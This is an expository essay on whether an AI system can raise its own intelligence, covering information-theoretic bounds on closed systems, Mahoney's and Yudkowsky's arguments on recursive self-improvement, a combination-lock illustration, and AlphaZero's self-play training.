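# Whether an AI can raise its own intelligence by learning from its environment

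## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is a change a system makes to itself that makes it better at its tasks. If the change also makes the system better at improving itself, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. Some of them expect this process to take machines well past human ability, as each version builds a better one. A simple objection is that whatever a program writes into its own code or memory came from that same code and memory. On this view, the program can rearrange its contents but never add to them, so a machine cannot raise its own intelligence.

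The usual reply is that a machine can also take in information from outside itself. Children learn by observing and trying things, and biologists found out about bacteria the same way.

A system's environment is everything outside it that it can observe or act on, including texts, people, other programs and the physical world. A closed system receives nothing from its environment after it starts except computing power, while an open system continues to receive observations or feedback. The objection, if it is sound, applies to closed systems, and the reply describes open ones, so they may both be true. But the reply is incomplete, because a system can take in information without becoming more intelligent.

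### Origins

The best-known precursor of the objection is a remark by the English mathematician Ada Lovelace about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unbuilt design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. In notes written in the 1840s, she said that the Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was not discussing self-improvement, but her remark is easily extended to it, since a machine that originates nothing will not originate a better machine.

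A century later Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave her several answers. One was that the same charge might apply to people, since no one could be sure that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Another was that people who think machines can never surprise anyone wrongly assume that a mind that has a fact also has all its consequences. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians especially prone to this mistake. Working out consequences takes effort, and the result can be new even to the person who supplied the facts.

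Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind, a "child machine", and then educating it. He reckoned that writing an adult mind by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years. He supposed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Most of what the grown machine contained would have come from its teachers and its experience, which is the reply to the objection in its original form.

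Turing also saw two difficulties with the idea of a learning machine. The first was how learning could change the rules of a machine that runs on fixed rules. His answer was that learning changes only lesser rules, which claim to be valid only for a time, while the rules governing how the machine learns stay the same. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The second difficulty was that reward and punishment convey little information. A teacher who has no other channel can pass on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels too, especially a language in which the teacher could give the machine orders.

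Self-improvement then became part of the field's founding programme. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed it fifth among seven aspects of the AI problem that they hoped ten people could work on over two months. They wrote, in three sentences, that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some schemes for this existed and deserved study, and that the question could perhaps be studied abstractly.

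Half a century later, Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI*, many researchers in AI and cognitive science had come to call the idea of a machine that learns and improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Program after program had learned for a while and then "run out of steam" at a disappointingly low level. Critics most often cited AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which Hall finds ironic because they had come closest to the kind of learning that everyone wanted. Systems that learned from experience could learn only within an area their designers had marked out, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

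Hall also gives a more principled argument for the label. Every learner has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that make it prefer some generalisations to others that fit the same data. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows its range, so any learner quick enough to be useful will have limited generality. Hall nonetheless rejects the label, mainly because the scientific community as a whole seems to go on learning without a ceiling. The track record is not strong evidence for the label either, because it shows that many particular machines stalled, not that every possible machine must. It is also separate from the formal proofs about closed systems, and it counts only against improvement without limit, so a machine that improved itself a good deal and then stopped would not be a counterexample to the dictum.

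### Information, ability and authorship

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether the system gains information, whether it gains ability, and whether the system or its developers caused the gain.

A hard disk that records a million coin tosses holds more information than before but is no better at anything. The opposite case is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it used no human games, and that the rules of a game and the learning algorithm are both short to write down. By the standard measures AlphaZero acquired almost no information, a conclusion they regard as plainly wrong, yet its ability increased enormously. In a third case, a company collects new text, trains a new model on it and retires the old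 one. The company now has a better system that holds more information, but the old system did not contribute to the improvement.

Usage of "self-improvement" varies most on who makes the improvements. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) calls recursive self-improvement direct when the system makes all the modifications and indirect when, for example, a human scientist works alongside it. He adds that it is not really self-improvement when human scientists build better AI with better software tools, since the scientists themselves stay the same. More recent usage is looser. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, uses "self" only to describe the structure of the process, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise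 allows the loop to run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. It also says that anyone who calls such a process autonomous should specify how much the humans did and where, which seems right under any of these definitions.

The "where" matters because the work can be split between the system and something outside it. A system may produce a thousand attempts at a task while a separate evaluator (a game result, a test suite, a measurement or a person) determines which of them count as good. In Turing's scheme the evaluator was a person even at the highest level, where the experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another, taking the part that natural selection plays in evolution. The experimenter therefore improves the way such a machine learns, even though the machine learns for itself.

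Autonomy is also separate from the size of the gain. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns who selects and carries out the revisions, from effectiveness, which concerns what the revisions achieve. A system could rewrite itself daily without human help and still not improve.

Self-improvements also differ in how long they last and what they change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes revisions that vanish at the end of an episode, updates that carry over into later work, and changes to the procedure that generates, judges or admits future updates. Only changes to that procedure are candidates for recursive self-improvement, and even their gains may soon run out. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Applied to its own source code, it might gain 20%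 in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. He doesn't count buying more memory as recursive, but he would count inventing a faster kind of memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports as its first finding that "self-improvement" refers to more than one thing.

### Knowledge, skill and intelligence

"Ability" can also mean three different things. Knowledge is the facts a system holds, skill is its ability at a given task, and intelligence is its ability to acquire new skills efficiently. A traveller who memorises a Portuguese phrasebook has gained knowledge. She can ask the way to the station but will not understand the answer. After two years in Lisbon she has gained a skill, because she can speak the language. If she then learns her next language faster than she learned Portuguese, she may have become more intelligent.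 But if that language is Spanish, she starts out knowing half the words, so an unrelated language such as Turkish would be a fairer test.

This report uses the definition of intelligence from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which the AI researcher François Chollet equates it with "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks depart from that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge, get similar practice and then face tasks that neither could have expected, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent under this definition. The definition controls for knowledge and practice because a system with enough built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can score highly on any number of tasks and still be unable to do a new one.

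*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form with nearly the same title, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The narrow definition is useful here because it separates the added knowledge that the reply easily accounts for from the greater intelligence that the objection denies. It also suggests what to measure. A system's learning gain is its score with past experience minus its score without it, and a positive gain shows that the system learned something. Showing that it now learns better takes a further test on new tasks, with starting knowledge and practice held equal.

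### How a language model learns

Most of the systems at issue today are language models, which developers train in two main stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are random. A training program feeds the network text from books, websites and computer code. At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that actually comes next more probable. After trillions of words the network has learned grammar, facts and many ways of solving problems, because all of these help it predict the text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job. An evaluator scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts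 like the high-scoring ones more likely. Turing described the same principle for his child machine, in which a reward makes whatever led up to it more likely to happen again.

Developers normally don't change a model's weights once it is in use. What the model learns during a task stays in its context, which is the text it can read while it works, including the user's request, documents, the results of its own actions and its notes so far. A rule explained at the top of the context can change everything the model writes below it. When the task ends, the model loses that text unless someone, or the model itself, has saved it. Such a model lacks continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from task to task during use without losing what it learned before.

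### Measuring information

To test the objection one has to put a number on what a machine "has". Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by uncertainty. The unit is the bit, the amount in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so one toss of a fair coin yields one bit and ten tosses yield ten. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields only about 0.47 bits a toss, since the result is seldom a surprise, and a coin with two heads yields none. In general, if the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the uncertainty or entropy is

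H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Shannon deliberately left meaning out. A toss that decides a war and a toss that decides who washes up carry one bit each.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and a witness calls out the result. The call carries one bit about the coin if the witness is always right, and none if the witness calls at random. If the witness is right nine times in ten, the call carries about 0.53 bits, because 0.47 of the original one bit of uncertainty remains. Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric, so knowing the call reduces uncertainty about the coin by as much as knowing the coin reduces uncertainty about the call. When people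 say that a machine has learned about the world, they partly mean that the mutual information between its memory and the world has risen.

Shannon's measure needs a source with known probabilities, but Kolmogorov complexity needs no probabilities and applies to a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object. A million 7s in a row have very low complexity, because the program "print 7 a million times" produces them. A million digits drawn at random cannot be produced by any program shorter than a list of the digits, which takes about 3.3 bits per digit, or 3.3 million bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the counting argument for this: there are so few short programs that fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes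 an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount. No program can compute the complexity of every string, but ordinary file compression gives a usable estimate.

The first million digits of π look as patternless as the random ones, but their complexity is tiny because a short program can print them, and complexity does not include the program's running time. Here both measures differ from what people ordinarily mean by learning. Random digits score as high as possible, though they contain nothing to learn. Mathematicians worked hard for centuries to compute more digits of π, which score close to zero.

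Finzi and colleagues propose a third quantity, epiplexity, to close this gap. It measures the structure, as distinct from noise, that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A file of randomly generated passwords contains plenty of information in Shannon's sense but almost no epiplexity. Photographs of animals have a great deal, because a network trained on them learns patterns it can reuse elsewhere. The amount depends on the observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator is indistinguishable from noise to any observer with limited computing power who lacks the short key that produced it. An observer with unlimited time could work out the key, and the classical theories define information for observers of that kind.

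## The argument that a closed system cannot add information to itself

The objection that a machine cannot get more out of itself than its makers put in has exact mathematical versions. One limits the length of the programs the machine can write, another what it can know about the world, and a third which problems it could ever solve. Mathematicians accept the theorems behind all three, but there is disagreement over what they imply about intelligence.

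### Program length

Suppose a program p₀ writes a successor p₁, which writes p₂, and so on, with no input and no randomness. Anyone who has p₀ can recover a later program by running p₀, then running whatever it wrote, and repeating this n times. So a complete description of the n-th successor needs only the text of p₀, the number n, and a short routine that does the running and counting. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, written K, this means that

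K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₀) + K(n) + c,

where c is the length of the routine and stays the same however many generations there are.

Only K(n) grows, and very slowly. A number close to a million takes 20 binary digits, and marking where it ends can take up to about ten more. A million generations of rewriting therefore add roughly 20 to 30 bits, about as much as three or four letters of text. Doubling the generations adds about one more bit.

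Under the bound for a single generation, each program could be more complex than its parent by the constant c. These increases don't add up to a lot over a million generations, because the same short routine serves for every generation and the description has to include it only once.

This argument entered the debate on self-improvement in 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement, a simulated world whose agents make themselves more intelligent without help. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which an outside test picks the winners, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. One of his reasons for doubt was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine more complex than itself.

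Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, replied that this is not quite true. His counterexample was a machine that copies itself exactly, except for a model number that goes up by one each time. No two copies are the same, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one or simpler, so at some point a machine must build a copy more complex than itself. The extra complexity is all in the model number, the K(n) term in the bound. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the example and cited the correct general theorem, which says that the complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input plus a small constant. He did not think it mattered much for AI, because a billion PCs can do vastly more than one PC without being vastly more complex in Kolmogorov's sense.

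That September Mahoney announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program, with a draft paper that defined the idea formally. Yampolskiy summarises the definitions in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015). A goal is a function that gives a score to any number a program outputs, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising without limit as it gets more time. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the goal and the first scores higher in the same time. A self-improving program prints an improved version of itself when given a special input, and each new version does the same, forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the n-th version grows no faster than the logarithm of n, in line with the bound above. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

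Mahoney's own figures suggest how little information a closed system can add to itself. He estimated that a human brain can learn about a billion bits of knowledge, while the genes that build it hold some ten million bits. To gain a billion bits from its generation count alone, a closed chain of programs would need about 2 to the power of a billion generations, a number with some 300 million digits. People can learn that much in a few decades because they take in information through their senses.

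But the same definitions also weaken the objection, because in Mahoney's model a program can improve forever while gaining almost no information. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and the n-th program prints n × t when given t steps. Each program scores higher than the one before it, the scores have no upper limit, and the programs differ only in the value of n.

Mahoney soon found his definitions unsatisfactory. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he conceded that they did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from any program that does better with more time. He wanted to capture improvement that uses no outside information beyond what was available at the start. He might count books on how to write books, or the computer-aided design of faster computers, but not machine learning, human education or evolution. Because he left learning from the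 environment out of the definition, his bound cannot be evidence that such learning fails.

### Information about the outside world

The bound on program length also fails if the system has a source of randomness. A program that records coin tosses can grow in complexity without limit while learning only about the coin, so mutual information is the better measure.

Let X be some uncertain fact about the outside world, and let Pₜ be the whole state of the system after t rounds, including its weights and any notes it keeps. In each round the system generates data, perhaps with some random sampling, and trains on them to reach the state Pₜ₊₁. A standard theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

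I(X; Pₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Pₜ).

The proof is short. Take the information about X in the old and new states together, and count it in two ways. Starting from the old state, the total is I(X; Pₜ) plus whatever the new state adds. It adds nothing, because the system made it from the old state and from coin tosses that have no connection with X. Starting from the new state, the total is I(X; Pₜ₊₁) plus whatever the old state adds to that, which is I(X; Pₜ | Pₜ₊₁). The two totals must be equal, so

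I(X; Pₜ₊₁) = I(X; Pₜ) − I(X; Pₜ | Pₜ₊₁).

The last term is the information the system lost during the round. It cannot be negative, so at best a closed system loses none.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this inequality in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* for language models that write their own exercises and then train on their own answers. They call it "Generative Containment" and note that it holds for every method of data generation and training. Its assumption fails if the process includes ground-truth checks or outside data.

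How much such signals can add is the subject of a companion result. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the same theorem to a system that also receives an outside signal. If Fₜ is the feedback that arrives in round t, the bound becomes

I(X; Pₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Pₜ) + I(X; Fₜ | Pₜ).

The new term is the information the feedback provides about X beyond what the system already had. It formalizes the reply that a machine can learn from its environment. Under the theorem that rules out any gain for a closed system, an open system can gain at most this amount. The term is zero if the feedback is unrelated to X or only repeats information the system already had. The system may gain less than the term allows, since it can receive an informative signal and fail to store it.

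The argument's conclusion depends on what counts as part of the system. Li and colleagues include only the model's current state, so they treat a proof checker, a fixed set of grading rules or a frozen judge as an outside signal, even if it runs on the same computer. If the developers install the checker at the start and then cut all outside connections, the model and checker together form a closed system, and the closed bound applies to the pair. The model may still learn from the checker, but the pair cannot gain any information about the outside world that neither part held at the start.

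Openness also differs from dependence on people. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the example of an automated scientist that reads instruments, searches databases and runs experiments. It is very open to its environment, though it might need hardly any human help. Their main concern is whether the system keeps some channel that can show its current beliefs to be wrong.

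The inequality limits a system only when X is uncertain. Mathematics fixes the trillionth digit of π, so in Shannon's theory the digit has zero entropy, and no system has any information about it, not even one that has just computed it. For such an X the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0, so it places no limit on what a closed system can work out. Wang and colleagues let X stand for the "target capability" that a model is trying to acquire, which the theorem does not easily cover. In their experiments, models trained on their own output became more accurate for several rounds before they declined. These early gains would have been impossible if accuracy were the same as information about X.

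### A lock with four digits

A four-digit combination lock illustrates both bounds. It has 10,000 equally likely codes, so someone who knows nothing about the code lacks log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information.

First, suppose that the system can enter codes but never finds out whether the lock has opened. Even if it thinks for a year, practises on a million simulated locks and rewrites itself to type faster, it will still have no information about this lock's code, and any code it names will have one chance in 10,000 of being right.

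Suppose the lock now signals yes or no after each attempt. The first signal is almost certain to be no, so it carries only about 0.0015 bits on average. A system that remembers its failures can rule out one code at a time. After 5,000 failures it has gained exactly one bit, because half the codes remain. It needs about 5,000 attempts on average and 10,000 at worst. A system that forgot its failures and guessed at random would receive the same kind of feedback but need 10,000 attempts on average.

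If the lock instead shows which digits are correct, the first answer carries about 1.9 bits, over a thousand times as much. The system can try 0000, then change every wrong digit to 1, then change every digit that is still wrong to 2, and so on. It opens the lock in ten attempts at most and in about eight and a half on average. Only the feedback differs between the cases. The code contains 13.3 bits in all of them, and the system needn't be any cleverer in the last case than in the others.

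A clever system can still gain something by asking better questions. If it can ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the code is below 5,000, 14 questions are always enough. Thirteen are too few, because 13 answers have only 8,192 possible patterns and there are 10,000 codes. By a general theorem of this kind in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a learner that must identify one of 2ʳ possible rules from yes-or-no answers needs at least r answers in the worst case, no matter how it revises itself between questions.

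The paper also tests what self-revision can do within that limit. A learner had to identify a hidden rule with twelve unknown bits by questioning a teacher, and partway through the tasks the experimenter changed which inputs came up most often. After the change, a learner that had been revising its own program for choosing questions could answer about 50% of the inputs with certainty, averaged over the stages before it finished, compared with 9% for a learner with a frozen program. Both needed all twelve answers to finish. The experiment shows a system getting better at using its feedback while the amount of feedback it needs stays fixed. It does not favour self-revision as a method, because a simple standard method for choosing questions reached 53% with much less computation.

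Once the lock is open, the system knows one code. It can reopen this lock immediately, but it still needs to find 13.3 bits to open the next one. The open bound guarantees only that this kind of gain is possible.

### Which problems a system can solve

The third version of the objection concerns problems that no program can solve. In the 1930s Turing proved that the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever, is one of these. Could a system that starts out unable to solve such a problem rewrite itself until it can?

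*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* defines C(A) as the class of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can solve, however long it takes. Here A is whatever the system can consult for exact answers, such as a database or a teacher, or nothing at all. The paper then considers a system that can revise any part of itself, including its memory, its tests and the part that makes the revisions. A single fixed program with access to A could simulate every step of this process, as long as a program can carry out each revision. The fixed program can therefore solve every problem that the evolving system solves, so those problems were in C(A) from the start.

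With an outside resource E, such as a second teacher, a system could at most solve the class of problems that a program can solve using A and E together. This class is no larger than before if a program could have worked out E's answers from A. An agent that passes each question to E gains whatever E can answer without changing its own code. Self-improvement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching a higher class.

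Finite learning cannot raise the class either. Suppose an infallible teacher answers a million halting questions, and the system stores the answers. A program with the same table written into its text was already possible, and it could give those answers without the teacher. The same is true of any finite set of training data, including everything people have ever written. The system can reach a higher class only with a resource that stays available for an unlimited range of future questions and whose answers no program could compute from A. On this version of the objection, an open system that learns from a finite stock of observations stays in the same class as a closed one.

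This is less damaging for machines than it sounds, because C(A) is a very coarse measure. It ignores running time, so it includes problems that would take any physical computer too long to solve. It also doesn't measure whether a particular system will find the right program. For example, a lock might have a four-digit code. Ten thousand one-line programs each print a different code, and all of them are in the class, but only one prints the code that opens the lock. A closed system can list all ten thousand programs, but it cannot tell which one is right.

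The paper turns this last point into a theorem. If two situations look identical in everything a system can observe but require different answers, no rule can be right in both, however much computing power the system has. Only a further observation that differs between the two can help. For example, a system cannot deduce which of two goals a person has privately chosen, but after one truthful message about the choice, it can act without any more help.

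A system's performance can rise indefinitely within its class. The paper's simplest case is an agent with a slow method that solves every instance of some problem. When idle, the agent solves the instances in order and stores the answers in a table. It can then quickly answer an ever-growing range of questions, although it could in principle have answered all of them slowly from the beginning.

### From information to intelligence

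The claim that a machine cannot raise its own intelligence follows from these theorems only if greater intelligence requires more information. Several people have tried to defend this premise or to avoid it.

The most direct version of the argument does not use the concept of information. Mahoney listed among his doubts that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent reliably "would already be that smart", and Yampolskiy turns this into a proof. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but it rewrites itself and the new version can. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting was part of its way of solving the problem, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works if "cannot solve" means that the program would never arrive at a solution by any route in any amount of time, but it fails if the phrase has its everyday meaning. A chess program that cannot find a certain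 checkmate within a minute might spend a week writing itself a faster search and then find the mate in a minute, which most people would call an improvement.

A later argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes it from a Twitter user called @atroyn. @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and argues that a program that predicts more of the world must capture more of its complexity, so a more intelligent program must be more complex. @atroyn also holds that a program cannot write a successor more complex than itself, and concludes that no program can write a more intelligent successor.

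The post rejects the second step. An ideal reasoner might be quite short to describe, since the description would need only its starting assumptions and a rule for updating them. A flawed reasoner can take far longer to describe, because the description has to include all its particular mistakes. One commenter gives the example of a program that stores a hundred measurements of a ball's flight above the Moon and draws straight lines between them. Its successor is shorter and predicts better because it stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola.

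@atroyn's defenders in the comments point out that he may have meant something narrower. If the first program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does, then any program that predicts better must be at least as long. This seems right, but it is hard to see why it would apply to real systems, since people write the first program and they don't write the shortest possible programs. Another commenter mentions a similar result that is true: a program that can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. So complexity does limit one very broad kind of predictive ability, but a program can be far below its limit and still have plenty of room to improve without becoming more complex.

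The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) had made the same point about the halting problem in *Complexity and Intelligence*. A program can solve the halting problem only for programs up to about its own size. The argument he attacks concludes that a system must become more complex to solve more cases, and that it must look out at the world because a closed system cannot add to its own complexity. Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur. The theorem shows that great ability of this sort requires high complexity, but the argument depends on the converse, that adding complexity adds ability. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too," he writes, and it would not help anyone with mathematics. The theorem also gives only an upper limit. He would be astonished if any machine with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50.

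He also argues that low complexity is compatible with enormous ability. The laws of physics might fit into a few hundred bits. A program of that size, with unlimited memory and time, could simulate a universe in which life evolves, builds civilisations and does mathematics for trillions of years. By this measure, everything those civilisations discovered would contain only a few hundred bits, far fewer than it takes to specify one human brain, but nobody would conclude that the brain was more powerful. A single planet is also more complex than the universe that contains it, because a description of the planet has to specify which planet it is. On this view, looking at the stars mainly tells an observer where it is, which it could not have deduced.

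Yudkowsky goes further and doubts that outside input adds much mathematical ability even in principle. If a brilliant proof appeared in the sky, a closed system with unlimited memory could already have found it by listing every possible sight and its own reaction to each. If a light in the sky flashed correct answers to questions about whether programs halt, a system could benefit only if its makers had built it to trust the light, because it could not check the answers itself.

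This part of the argument depends heavily on unlimited memory. There are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots, so no physical machine could list everything it might see in even one small frame. A proof in a book can therefore be very useful to a real machine, even though the machine could in principle have derived everything in it. Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that closed systems cannot become more able, but it does not establish how much ability a closed system on actual hardware could gain. He says that one running on a laptop might be more limited in practice.

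Yudkowsky concedes that closed systems have an absolute limit. His example is the Busy Beaver function, BB(n), which is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states takes before stopping, among those that do stop. Anyone who knew BB(100) could tell whether any 100-state machine ever stops by running it for that many steps and checking whether it was still going. He thinks a mind without senses could never work out BB(100). He doesn't think humanity's descendants could either, even with infinite time and the whole universe to observe, and guesses that they might reach BB(15) or BB(20). The limit is no reason to expect a closed system to stall anywhere near human ability, and giving the system access to its environment would not remove the limit.

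### What a closed system must lack

The objection does hold for facts that could have been otherwise. A system that starts without the code to a lock, the result of last week's election or the Portuguese words for numbers cannot deduce them, however intelligent it becomes. It has to get them, directly or indirectly, from its environment.

The limit on a closed system depends on what information it had at the start, which may be a great deal. A language model cut off from the world after pretraining has taken in trillions of words, and it may hold many facts whose consequences it has never worked out. As Zenil and colleagues put it, conservation of information "sets a ceiling", and different search methods can make different parts of the same information usable. Epiplexity is one attempt to measure the usable part.

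For abilities that don't depend on such facts, the theorems set no limit that anyone is likely to reach. Every good chess move follows from the rules of chess, and every provable theorem of arithmetic follows from the axioms, so a system that has the rules or axioms still has to find the moves or theorems but needs no further facts. Many useful abilities depend partly on facts about the world. A doctor needs to reason well, which might improve with practice on invented cases, and to know which diseases are going around this winter.

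A sealed system could probably also raise its intelligence, in Chollet's sense of efficiency at acquiring new skills, in some ways but not others. A learner picks up a skill quickly when its inductive bias suits the task, and which biases suit our world depends partly on contingent facts about that world. A sealed system could become a more efficient learner by finding faster methods or by drawing better assumptions from evidence it already holds. But if that evidence gave no hint that its assumptions were wrong for the outside world, it could not discover this by thinking further.

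## What a system can gain from computation alone

Multiplying 7,919 by 6,841 takes a minute or two with pencil and paper. Recovering the two numbers from their product, 54,173,879, may take more than 800 trial divisions. Because both numbers are prime, the product determines them, so in Shannon's terms they add no information to it, but they are still worth knowing and can only be found by computation.

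A system with limited computing power has not worked out most of the consequences of its own facts and rules, and the classical bounds do not rule out improvement from working out more of them. How much it can improve this way is an empirical question, and the first convincing evidence came from board games.

### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It began learning each game with the rules, a neural network with random weights, and methods for searching through possible moves and training the network. It had no human games to copy, no opening book and no table of what the pieces are worth. Stockfish, the champion chess program it later played, judged positions by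 features that human grandmasters had worked out. People designed AlphaZero's network and search too, but they didn't build in any knowledge of how to play chess well.

The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At the start, both are noise. Before each move, the program searches by playing out many short continuations from the current position. At each step, it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. The share of continuations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**.

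These new probabilities are usually better than the network's own. Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to capturing a pawn with the queen. The search follows the capture for a few moves, finds that the opponent takes the queen, and then mostly explores other moves. The search uses the same network, but it also applies it to later positions, where the consequences of the capture are plain. If a continuation reaches checkmate, the program doesn't need the network's evaluation, because the rules determine the result.

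AlphaZero then trains on what the search found. It plays a whole game against itself, choosing each move according to **π**, and records the result *z* as −1, 0 or 1. The training program adjusts the weights θ to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third only keeps the weights small. After enough training, the network gives, without any search, roughly the moves it once needed a search to find. A search that uses this better network finds even better moves, which become the next training data.

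Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and 64 more training the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match, it then won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with two draws. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from choosing which positions to examine. During training, it discovered on its own the twelve openings people play most often.

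After the start, this system received nothing from outside except computing power. It determined the results of its games using its own copy of the rules. A closed system therefore went from random play to superhuman play, so the objection fails as a claim about skill. It is stronger as a claim about intelligence. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The learning method also did not change during training, and would have needed just as long to learn a fourth game.

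### Where the knowledge came from

The trained networks contain tens of millions of numbers, while the rules of chess, as Finzi and colleagues note, fit into a few hundred bytes. A trained network still contains almost no information by the classical measures, because a short program and the starting value of its random number generator are enough to rebuild it. But running that program takes thousands of chips, so it is a poor substitute for the network for anyone without them.

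Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a perfect chess player contains less information than an excellent one. A short program could play perfectly by following every possible game to its end and working backwards to the best move. It would need far more time than any physical computer will ever have, but Kolmogorov complexity depends on the length of the shortest program, not its running time.

Epiplexity removes the oddity by putting a time limit into the definition. Let X be the data and T the time allowed. The candidates are programs P that run within T and give a probability to every possible version of the data. Let P* be the candidate that makes the sum

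|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

as small as possible. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits that someone who has the program needs to pin down the actual data. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the winning program, |P*|. What remains, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which is everything that looks random to an observer with that much time.

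The best program includes a rule for a regularity if the rule saves more bits than it takes to state. In English text, for instance, *u* nearly always follows *q*. If this rule takes 100 bits to state and saves four bits at each of a thousand *q*s, the best program will include it, which adds 100 bits to the text's epiplexity and subtracts 4,000 from its apparent randomness.

Computation can create information when information is measured for an observer with limited computing time. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, which turn a key of *k* bits into a string of *n* bits. The string's time-bounded entropy is almost *n*, although its Shannon entropy is at most *k*. This doesn't help a learner, because the string has almost no epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure. The theorems about structure are much weaker. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the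 epiplexity of some data keeps growing with their size, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, far too slow to account for a chess network. The evidence that computation can create a lot of structure therefore comes from experiments.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, because nobody can search through all programs. The network predicts each piece of data before training on it, and its loss measures, in bits, how improbable the data was under that prediction. If the loss is plotted against the amount of data seen, the area between the curve and its final level approximates the information that the network absorbed. For example, if the loss fell steadily from 10 bits a word to 6 over the first million words and then stayed there, the estimate would be two million bits. The estimate is large only for data on which the network keeps improving for a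 long time. It is almost zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and very small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

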